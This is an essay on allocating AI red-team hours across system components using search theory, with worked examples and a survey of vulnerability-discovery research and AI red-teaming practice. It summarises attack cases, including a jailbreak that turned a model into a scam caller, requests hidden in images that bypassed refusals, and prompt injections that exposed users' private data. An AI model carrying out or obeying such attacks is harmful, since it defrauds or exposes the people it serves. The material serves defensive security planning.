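A red team has to decide how long to spend on each of the servers, gateways, connectors, runtimes and models it tests. Flaw counts alone are a poor guide, because testers may find most of a buggy component's flaws in the first few days and few after that. A better method is to compare what testers would expect to find with another hour on each component, using mathematics first developed for hunting submarines.

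### The rule

Suppose a component contains N flaws, and a tester finds each hidden flaw at a steady rate λ. A rate of 0.05 per hour means that any particular flaw takes 20 hours to find on average. After t hours, each flaw has a probability of e^(−λt) of still being hidden, so the average number found is

N(1 − e^(−λt))

Each hour finds fewer flaws than the last, because fewer are left. If each flaw has a harm weight w, then after t hours the tester is finding harm at a rate of

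wNλe^(−λt)

per hour. This is the harm of one flaw (w), times the number still hidden (Ne^(−λt)), times the rate at which the tester finds each one (λ).

Now suppose the team has a fixed number of hours. If another hour would produce more at the gateway than at the front end, the team should move an hour from the front end to the gateway. It can keep improving its plan this way until the next hour is worth the same in every component it tests. The best division therefore equalises wNλe^(−λt) across those components. Call the common value μ. A component whose first hour is worth less than μ gets no time. For the others, solving for t gives

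t = ln(wNλ / μ) / λ

and the team picks the μ that makes the hours add up to its total.

Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of flaws in a component adds the same number of hours whether it started with 4 flaws or 400. With λ at 0.05 and μ fixed, that is about 14 hours.

### An example with 100 hours

The table describes three components, using invented figures.

| Component | Flaws (N) | Rate per hour (λ) | Harm per flaw (w) | Value of the first hour |
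|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | 2 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.2 |

A could be a chat front end with many mild flaws, and C could be a gateway with two serious flaws that take a long time to find. The flaws have a total harm of 24. Here is how much of that total the team would find, on average, under each of four plans.

| Plan | Hours on A | Hours on B | Hours on C | Harm found |
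|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best division | 36.5 | 18.1 | 45.4 | 16.7 |
| Equal division | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.2 |
| In proportion to flaws | 62.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| Everything on A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 9.9 |

C gets the most hours even though it has the fewest flaws. Dividing the time in proportion to flaw count loses about 13% of the achievable value, and spending it all on A loses 41%. An equal division loses only 3%, which is reassuring for a team that knows little about the true numbers. Equal division would do worse if the system also had several components with almost nothing to find.

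The harm weights strongly affect how the hours are divided. If every flaw has a weight of 1, C gets only 9.6 hours. A team should agree on the weights before it starts, since people can easily adjust them afterwards to justify whatever they tested.

With equal weights, the team finds 13 of the 16 flaws on average and misses about three. If the number of flaws in each component follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that none remains is e^(−3), or about 5%, so even a well-planned test will probably leave at least one flaw that an attacker could find.

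### Search theory

Bernard Koopman and his colleagues founded search theory in a US Navy antisubmarine research group during the Second World War. Koopman's *The Theory of Search* (1957) treated the subject as an extension of his 1953 paper on the best distribution of effort. According to Richardson's *Search Theory* (1986), Koopman's original solution used the same exponential curve as the formula above. His problem was to find a single target with a known probability of being in each area. The mathematics is the same if we replace that probability with the number of flaws in each area. Iida (1984) added a cost for each unit of search time and rewards for finding the target in each place, which play the same part as harm weights.

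Richardson also describes a result from L. D. Stone's 1975 book *Theory of Optimal Search*. When returns diminish, a searcher who makes the best use of each successive hour also makes the best use of the total. A red team can therefore follow the rule without knowing how many hours it will get. In the example, it should spend its first 18 hours on A, until another hour there is worth no more than the first hour on B or C. After that, it should spend 56% of its time on C and 22% each on A and B.

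Iida's search cost can help a team decide when to stop. After 100 hours, the next hour is worth 0.08, or about one mild flaw every 12 hours. If the company would not pay for 12 hours of testing to find one mild flaw, the team should stop at 100 hours or earlier.

The rule ignores the time it takes to start work on a component. Richardson wrote in 1986 that search problems with switching costs could not yet be solved exactly, but with three components we can compare the alternatives. Without B, the team's best result is 15.6. If B needs more than about 13 hours of preparation, such as setting up hardware and accounts, the team gets a better result by skipping it.

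Paid bug hunters also appear to switch targets when their returns fall. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected US firms early access to a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities. The firms began finding more flaws in their own code, so outside researchers faced more competition there. After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were no less likely to be active in a given month, so they seem to have moved their effort rather than given up.

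### When nobody knows the numbers

A real team does not know N or λ. It could try to estimate them from how quickly its rate of finds falls, but data from a short test are very noisy. In the example, a tester can expect to find 3.9 of A's flaws in the first ten hours and 2.4 in the next ten. If the counts follow Poisson distributions, there is about a one in three chance that the tester finds at least as many flaws in the second ten hours as in the first. A team can estimate its current yield much more easily than it can separate that yield into a number of flaws and a discovery rate.

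The overlap between two testers' findings can be used to estimate how many flaws a component has. Suppose two testers examine the same component independently. One finds six flaws, the other finds five, and three are the same. The second tester found half of the first tester's flaws, so if all flaws were equally easy to find, the second tester's five are probably about half of the total, or about ten flaws. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking animals and counting how many they catch again. The estimate will usually be too low, because both testers tend to find the easy flaws.

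The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, also uses repeats. If a tester has made n finds, counting repeats, and f₁ flaws have appeared exactly once, then the chance that the next find is new is roughly

f₁ / n

Marcel Böhme has applied this idea to fuzzing, treating each program behaviour as a species that may have appeared many times, once or never. Fuzzing suits the method because a fuzzer triggers the same faults repeatedly and can log each occurrence. Suppose a fuzzer has crashed an inference server 200 times, and four of the flaws caused only one crash each. The next crash then has about a 2% chance of revealing a new flaw. If 12 of 40 finds at the gateway are flaws seen only once, the chance there is 30%. Comparing the two components requires multiplying each chance by the number of finds per hour and by the likely harm.

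Some flaws are much harder to find than others, which makes early results look too promising. Suppose five of A's ten flaws have a discovery rate of 0.09 and the other five have a rate of 0.01. The average is still 0.05, but after 36.5 hours the team will have found 6.3 flaws rather than 8.4, and most of those left will be hard to find. De Guenin's *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961) extended Koopman's theory to discovery curves of any shape. As long as returns diminish, the team should still equalise the value of the next hour across areas, but it needs a better estimate of that value than the simple exponential gives.

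A team can keep correcting its estimates with a bandit rule, which takes its name from a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. One common version gives each component a score:

score = y + c√(ln T / t)

Here y is the harm found per hour so far, t is the time spent on the component, T is the time spent on all components, and c sets how strongly the team favours components it knows little about. The team tests every component briefly, spends the next block of time on the one with the highest score, then updates the scores. A component's yield falls as testers find its flaws, unlike the machines' payouts in the standard problem, which stay the same, so the team should calculate y from its recent hours.

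A simpler option is to reserve some time, perhaps 20 of the 100 hours, for components that look unpromising. Without that reserve, a team can abandon a component too early. In the example, ten hours on C have a 67% chance of revealing nothing. If the team then drops C and divides the rest of its time between A and B, it will find harm worth 12.7 on average, compared with 15.8 under the original plan. Yields can also change during a long project, as they did in OpenClaw, where the part with the most advisories in February produced only 11% of the next batch.

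### When attackers respond

The rule maximises the harm that testers find, but an attacker will choose among the flaws the testers miss. In a security game, the defender chooses a plan and the attacker picks the best response to it. The defender tries to make that best response as poor as possible for the attacker, so the weakest component matters more than the total number of flaws found.

Suppose an attacker has 20 hours to spend on one component, is as skilled as the testers, and knows the figures in the example. Suppose also that a break-in does harm w, however many flaws the attacker finds. After the best division of the team's 100 hours, the attacker can expect to do harm of 0.64 by attacking A or B, and 1.17 by attacking C. If the team instead spends 26 hours on A, 8 on B and 66 on C, the expected harm is 0.82 whichever component the attacker chooses. This cuts the most harm the attacker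 can expect to do by 30%, while the harm the testers find falls only from 16.7 to 16.0.

The best division depends on how capable the attacker is. If the attacker has unlimited time and will find any remaining flaw, the team should spend all 100 hours on C, and C will still be the most attractive target. Most companies face many attackers of varying skill, few of whom know which components the company has tested. A reasonable compromise is to start with the ordinary division and move some hours to the component where a break-in would do the most harm.

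Attackers may also learn a company's habits. If the company tests its gateway every spring and never tests its connectors, the connectors become the better target. Randomly choosing some of the components to test each time makes the gaps harder to predict.

Such games leave out a lot. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026), for example, models a race between people who would fix a vulnerability and people who would exploit it, but treats what happens after discovery as out of scope. Finding a flaw that developers take six months to repair is worth less to a red team than finding one they can repair tomorrow, so w should also reflect how soon a repair is likely.

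### Flaws that share a cause or form a chain

When several flaws come from one mistake, finding one of them can quickly lead a tester to the rest. Suppose all ten of A's flaws have the same cause. The team will find the first in about two hours on average, because there are ten chances to notice it. If searching the code for the same mistake then takes five hours, the team finishes with A in seven hours, instead of spending 36.5 hours and finding only some of the flaws. It can spend the other 93 hours on B and C, which raises the total harm it can find from 16.7 to about 20.

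That first find is therefore worth as much as the whole class, such as OpenClaw's 13 name-matching flaws, plus any future flaws that a shared repair would prevent. In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) complain that the security world celebrates people who find individual vulnerabilities more than those who eliminate whole classes. A company can counter this by giving a red team as much credit for one root cause with ten instances as for ten separate flaws.

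Chains cause a different problem, because the rule adds up the value of each component separately. Suppose a severe attack needs one flaw in a tool and another in the command policy, and each has a discovery rate of 0.05 per hour. A team that spends 20 hours on each component has a 40% chance of finding both flaws. If it spends all 40 hours on one, it has no chance of finding the chain. The first hours on either component are worth little unless the team also tests the other, so the argument about moving one hour at a time no longer holds.

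Adding up the flaws in a chain can also exaggerate the value of repairs, since one repair breaks the chain. A red team can solve this by treating each plausible chain as a component with its own hours and harm weight, and giving the whole chain to one tester.

### Does finding flaws use them up?

The allocation rule assumes that each find leaves fewer flaws to discover. Security researchers have argued about this for more than 20 years. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) examined vulnerability reports for one release each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux. It compared the number of reports per quarter with an exponential decline of the same form as the formula above, and found no statistically significant fall for any of the four releases. It also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, and only the 1999 group clearly declined.

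Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant discovery rate, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. Each release had only 39 to 111 recorded flaws. Three of the four fitted trends were downward, but chance could explain them.

He also argued that publishing a flaw has a cost, because it tells attackers about a weakness that many users have not yet fixed. Let C_pub be the cost of attacks after publication, C_priv the cost of attacks while only a few attackers know of the flaw, and p the chance that an attacker would have found it anyway. Publication reduces the expected cost only if

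p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If C_priv is a quarter of C_pub, then p must be above 80%. This inequality matters when a red team finds a flaw in a widely used open-source server. It matters much less for a mistake in the company's own configuration, which the company can fix without telling anyone.

People disagreed about the size of p. Rescorla assumed that every remaining flaw was equally likely to be found next, so two people would rarely find the same one in a program with many flaws. Ozment challenged that view in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. Thor Lancelot Simon also objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, different people tended to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and needed more study.

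*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) is the best-known evidence that the supply of flaws in existing code shrinks over time. Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security, and used its code history to work out when each flaw first appeared. Reports of flaws already present in May 1998 fell from 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year study to 28 in the second. The decline was slow, as it took at least 2.6 years for people to report half of these flaws.

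Ozment and Schechter used a statistical model to estimate that people had reported 67.6% of these old flaws by the end of the study. That percentage is hard to interpret because the model sets no upper limit on the number of flaws. Simple exponential models did not fit their data, which is another reason to treat the allocation formula as an approximation.

Later studies have not settled the matter. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities. It found that the number of remaining flaws was falling in both programs, although newer code was not necessarily safer. Such studies count only flaws that have been found, so recent versions may look safer than they are. *The Tip of the Iceberg* (Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues, 2020) found no clear evidence that fixing vulnerabilities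 in Debian reduced the rate at which people found new ones, even in stable releases.

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured how long flaws last instead of counting reports. Across 5,914 CVEs in 11 open-source projects, the average flaw lasted about four years, with project averages ranging from roughly two years in Chromium to seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential curve, which gives the formula some support. But the researchers warn that reports may fall because people have stopped looking, and neither they nor Ozment and Schechter measured how much effort went into the search.

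Mosk's study of Project Glasswing shows how much a new tool can find in code that skilled people have already searched. Firms with early access to the tool disclosed more than twice as many vulnerabilities, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it. So when a red team finds few flaws in a component, that may only mean that few are left that its current method can detect.

Finding more flaws should also leave fewer for attackers, but Mosk's evidence for this is weaker. The share of the firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number exploited did not change. If firms disclose more than twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share falls by more than half even if the extra finds prevented no attacks. Mosk considers the results consistent with defenders finding flaws first, but they don't show that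 attackers would have found those flaws.

### When developers keep adding flaws

In *RE*, a reply to the announcement of Rescorla's paper, Whelan (2004) compared fixing bugs to bailing out a leaking ship. Water comes in as fast as the sailor removes it, so the level stays the same, but it would be foolish to stop bailing. The comparison is unfair to Rescorla, who studied individual releases because their code did not change. It suits most AI software better, because developers constantly release new versions.

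*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) expresses the idea as an equation. A simplified version is

dU/dt = η − λU

where U is the number of hidden flaws, η is the rate at which developers introduce new ones, and λ is the rate at which testers find each hidden flaw. (The full equation also covers flaws that disappear when developers remove or rewrite code.) The number of hidden flaws eventually settles at η/λ. Suppose developers add two flaws a month and testers find each flaw at a rate of 0.1 per month. The software will settle at 20 hidden flaws, and testers will find two a month. If the testers double their effort, they will find more for a while, then return to two a month with only ten flaws hidden. A steady number of finds can therefore hide a real improvement.

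A red team should therefore plan to retest a component when it gains new code. If developers add a large feature to a gateway that the team has already tested thoroughly, N rises and the next hour there becomes more valuable. The team can reserve a few hours for major releases instead of using them all on the versions that exist at the start.

### Components with too many flaws to find

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos trace the wider argument to the security researcher Dan Geer, who asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Each repair makes a program noticeably safer if vulnerabilities are sparse, but hardly matters if they are dense. The two researchers prove that software as a whole can contain infinitely many vulnerabilities, using a program that generates new ones each time it runs. They say the proof does not apply to every individual program, so a team still has to judge each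 component separately.

Dense and sparse components can look the same at first. The table compares component A from the earlier example with an invented component D, which has a hundred times as many flaws, each a hundred times as hard to find.

| | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws at the start | 10 | 1,000 |
| Discovery rate per flaw per hour | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Flaws found in the first hour | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
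| Flaws found in 100 hours | 9.9 | 49 |
| Flaws left after 100 hours | 0.07 | 951 |
| Chance that an attacker finds a flaw in 20 hours, before testing | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| The same chance after testing and repairs | 4% | Over 99.9% |

If the flaws are equally harmful, the allocation rule would give D about 99 of every 100 hours, because its yield hardly falls. The team would report 49 flaws, but the attacker would be almost as certain to succeed as before. Rescorla attributes the general point to security engineer Ross Anderson, who argued that having many hard-to-find flaws favours attackers, because an attacker needs to find only one.

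A team can check for this problem by having two people test the component separately. If each spent 50 hours on A, they would find about eight of the same flaws. On D, each would find about 25 flaws, but they would probably have one or none in common. Many flaws with almost no overlap suggest a dense component, although two testers who use very different methods could get the same result.

Once a team suspects that a component is dense with flaws, it should stop trying to find them all and check how much damage an intruder could do, based on which credentials the component holds and what other machines it can reach. The team should also ask whether developers could remove a whole class of flaws, as some inference-server projects did by replacing pickle with a data-only format. An AI model that follows hostile prompts is probably the extreme case of a dense component.

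## How red teams choose targets in practice

Red teams rarely publish the figures needed for the allocation formula, such as how many hours they spent on each component and what they found there. They mostly publish advice and argument, much of the latter about whether AI red teams spend too long on the model and too little on the software around it.

### The model or the system

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that current practice "overindexes on model-specific behaviors" and neglects how models work inside applications. They propose micro-level red-teaming of the model and macro-level red-teaming of the whole system, from the decision to build it until its retirement. At the macro level, testers may begin by asking whether the problem needs AI at all.

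Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams seldom imitate realistic attackers, who take the easiest way into a system whether or not it involves AI. Using an earlier review, they compare 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on conventional red-teaming. All of the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the conventional papers did. None of the AI papers reported scanning a system or exploiting its ordinary software.

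That contrast probably overstates the gap in practice, because papers about AI red-teaming nearly always have an AI target, and researchers have little reason to write up a routine network scan.

A team would also spend its hours differently depending on which criticism it followed. Sinha and colleagues regard imitating an adversary as the defining feature of red-teaming, so they would have testers attack the weakest link. Majumdar and colleagues think red-teaming should not be strictly adversarial. They would bring in lawyers, ethicists and subject experts to question the design, leaving fewer hours for attacking the gateway.

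Red teams may focus on the model partly because of how their results are usually measured. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) calls the attack success rate a standard metric across the literature. A team judged by that rate has a reason to write more prompts, because finding an open port or a credential with excessive permissions does not change it.

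Defenders of model-focused testing point out that some harms involve no software flaw. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Microsoft's AI red team. The team used a jailbreak to make a language model accept the aim of scamming the person it was talking to, then connected it to speech software to create an automated scam caller. The attack exploited a weakness in the model's safety training and required no break-in, so a tester looking only for unauthorised access would have missed it. The team also acts as ordinary users, who can encounter harmful failures without attacking the system.

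Conventional testers may also not recognise some failures when they see them. Microsoft's team tested a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused written requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the request appeared inside an image. A code review would not reveal this weakness. Sinha and colleagues accept that AI fails in unfamiliar ways. Some failures appear only in rare situations, and testers often cannot tell why a failure happened, because a model has no readable source code.

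Some researchers conclude that AI needs its own disclosure centres and bug bounties, and that imposing cybersecurity's habits on it would hold back a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that components which are secure on their own can still fail in combination, so one team has to examine them together. They also note that cybersecurity already deals with flaws nobody can fully repair, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. The industry blocks known Spectre attacks and adds other layers of defence.

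This reply is a good argument for joint teams, but it does not address the scam caller case, where the weakness was in the model alone. How much time a team should spend on the model depends partly on who is testing. A developer has good reason to test its model heavily because it can retrain it, while a company that rents a model can usually fix only the surrounding software. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reviewed six exercises, and in five of them a company tested a single model or chatbot that it had developed. Red teams may therefore appear to neglect systems partly because of whose work gets published.

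### What practitioners say they test and find

Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with the harm an attack could cause and working backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. The same model poses more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction. A model's limits can also rule out some tests. For example, a small model may be unable to interpret encoded instructions, so testing it with them would probably waste time.

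The team also recommends trying simple attacks before sophisticated ones. Academic researchers often use gradient-based attacks, which calculate how each small change to an input affects the model's output. These need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which users of most commercial products don't have. The team found that handwritten prompts often worked as well or better.

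The red team's most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in several parts of a system. In one operation, the testers used prompt injections to learn which internal functions an application had and to make it write a script that called them. Running the script exposed users' private data. The attack depended on both the prompts and the software that ran the model's script.

*Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, a 2024 BlueHat India talk, covers the same team's work. Its abstract says that prompt injection gets the attention but "traditional security failures are still top billing". Its two examples are credentials left in the source code of a Copilot product and a jailbreak that led to code execution. The jailbreak is an odd example of a traditional failure, since it begins with the model. The abstract gives no counts, so "top billing" could refer to how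 many flaws the team found or how serious they were.

SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* lists the types of product the team tested:

| Type of product | Share |
|---|---|
| Apps and features | 45% |
| Models | 24% |
| Plugins | 16% |
| Copilots | 15% |

About three-quarters of the products were therefore systems built around models, which suggests that the critics' complaint applies less to Microsoft than to the academic literature. But this share doesn't measure effort, since the team could have spent a day on each plugin and a month on each model. The team also writes that it focused on application security in 2021 and has increasingly looked for harmful content since then.

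No red team appears to have published how many hours it spends on each component, or how many flaws it finds per hour in each. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* notes that industry teams do not disclose all their methods. A table from one large team showing hours, confirmed flaws and severity by component would help settle the dispute more than another position paper would.

OWASP's list of ten LLM risks includes some that mainly concern the model, such as prompt injection and data poisoning, and others that mainly concern the software around it, such as supply-chain risks and improper output handling. A red team can use the list to check a test plan for obvious gaps, but it names risks rather than components and doesn't specify how long to spend on each risk.

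Bug bounties reveal priorities more directly, because a company pays only for what is in scope. Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks, which gives outside researchers a reason to test their software rather than their models. Huntr's choice of projects shaped the public counts in a similar way. Sinha and colleagues add that leading AI providers' usage policies often give no legal protection to researchers acting in good faith.

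AI-written reports have also changed the rules of some bounties. In 2025, only about 5% of the reports sent to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, described real vulnerabilities, and its maintainer ended the bounty in January 2026. By October, he said he was receiving many good reports. Google's bounty for open-source software and GitHub's programme now require proof with each report, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether this helps.

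### What AI agents have made cheap

Lbath and colleagues report that by November 2026, AI agents had found and confirmed vulnerabilities in real software without human help. Some of these agents ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed from Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic restricted to selected partners. In a separate test on one company's code, 94.5% of the reports from an agent using the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro were correct.

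These figures cover only the flaws the agents reported. Nobody knows how many they missed, so a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. The figures also come from some of the best results available, so a red team using an ordinary setup may do worse.

Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, describe a more typical experience with general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their agents work in stages:

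1. Map the target, including its entry points and the libraries it uses.
2. Choose which types of flaw and which parts of the code to examine.
3. Propose specific flaws.
4. Test each proposal, and refine or discard those that fail.
5. Pass the survivors on for reporting, repair or combination with other flaws.

The agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications. Each report included a demonstration the agents had run on their own copy of the application. A second group of agents then kept only the flaws that a remote attacker could control, which removed half the reports. The researchers checked the rest by hand and still found many false positives.

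Some of the reported flaws worked only in the test environment. Others reflected a misunderstanding of what the application was for. In one case, an agent reported that a user could see another user's data, but the business intended both users to have access to that data. An agent that reads only the code may not be able to tell this, so somebody has to ask the application's owner.

Agents reduce the cost of testing most where they have the source code, can run a private copy, and can easily tell whether an attack worked. Many open-source chat front ends and connectors meet these conditions, and Akamai's review of official connectors already used AI. Inference servers cost more to scan because they may need graphics processors, and some of their faults depend on the timing of several requests. Agents can still help find timing faults. Bajaj and colleagues used one to direct a fuzzer towards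 related parts of the Linux kernel, and it found a timing flaw that more than four years of fuzzing and review had missed.

Closed-source components are harder to examine. Decompilers can turn a compiled program back into something like source code, but Bajaj and colleagues found that the quality of this reconstructed code strongly affected the agents' findings. One agent examining a device's firmware asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer so that it could check its theory.

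A company's own configuration is still hard to scan from code alone. Lbath and colleagues left network configuration out of their review because it has no comparable test of correctness. Finding an open port is easy, but deciding whether the port should be open, or whether a credential grants more access than it needs to, requires knowledge of the company.

Old security advisories can help a scan find more flaws. In a project that Bajaj and colleagues describe, agents rewrote 24 software libraries in a safer programming language, with instructions to avoid known flaws in the originals. Another agent, which also had the details of those flaws, still found an average of several of them per rewritten library in a single scan. A red team could likewise check for known mistakes, such as unpickling messages from the network, in every component that might repeat them.

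Scanning tools one at a time can miss flaws that involve several of them. Suppose a news tool saves its secret key in memory that all of an agent's tools share, and another tool sends the contents of that memory to an outside service to sync the user's preferences. Each tool looks harmless, but together they leak the key. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for such cases. It traces how data moves through the whole agent's code and uses a language model only for questions that cannot be answered from the code's structure, such as what a particular check is meant to do. The model cannot overrule a fact that the code analysis has established.

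The researchers ran ACaM on 43 real agents and found 123 paths that could lead to code execution or exposed credentials. They confirmed by hand that each path exists in the code. They also report about 1,800 paths of medium to high impact, but only another AI agent checked those. They built working demonstrations for ten of the findings. The others could still be harmful, though an attacker may not be able to use every path. ACaM needs Python source code, so it cannot examine a connector that an outside supplier runs.

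### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Cheap scanning moves the work to checking reports and repairing flaws. Lbath and colleagues compared how many reports from different programmes developers had fixed:

| Programme | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep, selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, selected reports | 62 | 58% |
| Anthropic, bulk reports reviewed by a firm | 1,871 | 25% |
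| Patch the Planet, bulk reports | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, bulk reports sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

The programmes differ in their targets, age and severity, so more careful selection of reports may not explain the higher share fixed. Even so, developers have not kept up with bulk reporting. In a sample of disclosures coordinated by the Zero Day Initiative, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026.

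Companies that scan their own code have done better at fixing flaws, and three large vendors shipped many times more fixes than before. A company's red team has a similar advantage with the company's own code and settings because it can work directly with the people who maintain them. But if it finds a flaw in an open-source inference server, its report joins the maintainers' queue.

A team can treat its own queue of scanner reports as another component in the allocation formula. If a share p of the reports is correct, each real flaw has an average harm of w, and each report takes h hours to check, then an hour of checking finds harm worth

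pw / h

Suppose each check takes half an hour and each real flaw has a harm of 1. If 25% of the reports are correct, an hour of checking finds flaws with a total harm of 0.5 on average. At curl's 2025 rate of 5%, the total falls to 0.1, and the testers may do better to stop checking reports and attack the gateway themselves. Checking reports about the most damaging components first raises the harm per flaw found in the early hours.

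### A worked plan for a company assistant

The following plan is illustrative, with invented hours and results. A company has an assistant with a chat page, an agent runtime, a model gateway, a self-hosted inference server, and twenty connectors. Its red team has 200 hours.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Inventory and trust boundaries | 20 |
| Automated scan of everything, and checking its reports | 40 |
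| Manual testing, in two rounds | 80 |
| Exercises across components | 30 |
| Reserved exploration | 20 |
| Retesting repairs | 10 |

**Inventory and trust boundaries.** The team first asks the company which outcomes it fears most, such as a fraudulent payment or the theft of customer emails. It then lists every component with its version, owner, credentials and development kit. Because of the AI incidents of 2026, the list also includes evaluation environments, the machines on which the company tests its agents.

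A trust boundary is a point where a component accepts something from a less trusted source. In this system, outsiders' emails enter the runtime, the model's output reaches the connectors, and employees' applications send requests to the gateway. The team writes down what the receiving component should check at each boundary, then tries to connect from the internet, from an employee's account and from an application server. If the inference server answers anyone but the gateway, the team can report that as a finding before reading any code.

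**Automated scan.** Agents scan all 24 components. If they produce about eight reports per application, as Bajaj and colleagues' agents did, the team will have roughly 190. Even if automated triage removes half, checking the rest at half an hour each would take 48 hours, nearly a quarter of the budget. The plan allows ten hours for running the scan and 30 for checking, which is enough for 60 reports. The team starts with reports that involve powerful credentials or components that many people can reach.

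**Manual testing.** The team divides the first 40 hours according to who can reach each component and what an attacker would gain there.

| Component | Who can reach it | What an attacker would gain | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Every employee and application | Keys for several model suppliers | 12 |
| Agent runtime | Anyone who can email an employee | The user's powers in every tool | 10 |
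| Five powerful connectors | The runtime and part of the office network | The ability to send mail, make payments and change code | 10 |
| Inference server | Only the gateway, if the settings are right | All users' current prompts | 5 |
| Chat page | Every employee | Stored conversations | 3 |

The hours budgeted for the runtime include an automated prompt-injection test using the company's actual tools and filters. The other fifteen connectors can only read low-sensitivity information, so they get the scan but no manual testing in this round. If the assistant also gave health advice to the public, the company would need a separate budget and medical experts to test that advice.

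The team runs three ten-hour exercises that span multiple components, and the same testers follow each one from start to finish. One tests whether a stranger's email can lead to a payment. Another tests whether an employee with the weakest account can obtain a supplier's key. The last starts with an attacker in control of one minor connector and tests what else they could reach. Twenty connectors form 190 pairs, too many to examine by hand, so the team uses a scanner like ACaM to find connectors that share memory, files or credentials.

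The team reserves 20 hours to explore components that look unpromising, including a few of the fifteen minor connectors, chosen at random. This is less than the fifth of the budget suggested earlier because the automated scan has already covered every component once.

After the first round, the team calculates the harm found per hour in each component. It counts flaws with the same root cause once, because another hour of testing is unlikely to yield a new discovery from the same mistake. Each component keeps three-quarters of its hours for the next round, and the rest go to the component with the most harm found per hour.

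| Component | First round | Harm found | Harm per hour | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 19 |
| Agent runtime | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 7.5 |
| Five powerful connectors | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 7.5 |
| Inference server | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Chat page | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 2 |

In this example, the testers found the same mistake in four of the five connectors. The team counts it once, because counting it four times would raise the connectors' yield to 0.40 and make them look more promising than the runtime. The team also has an agent search the other fifteen connectors for the same mistake, which should take much less time than another round of manual testing.

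The team moves only a quarter of the hours because results from short tests are noisy. If testers find one flaw every 12 hours on average in a component, they will find two or more in a 12-hour round about 26% of the time. Finding no flaws in the inference server in five hours is also weak evidence that it has few. If testers could find a flaw there every ten hours on average, they would have a 61% chance of finding none in five. The team therefore keeps four of the five hours on the server, and can add some from the reserve if a new version arrives during the test.
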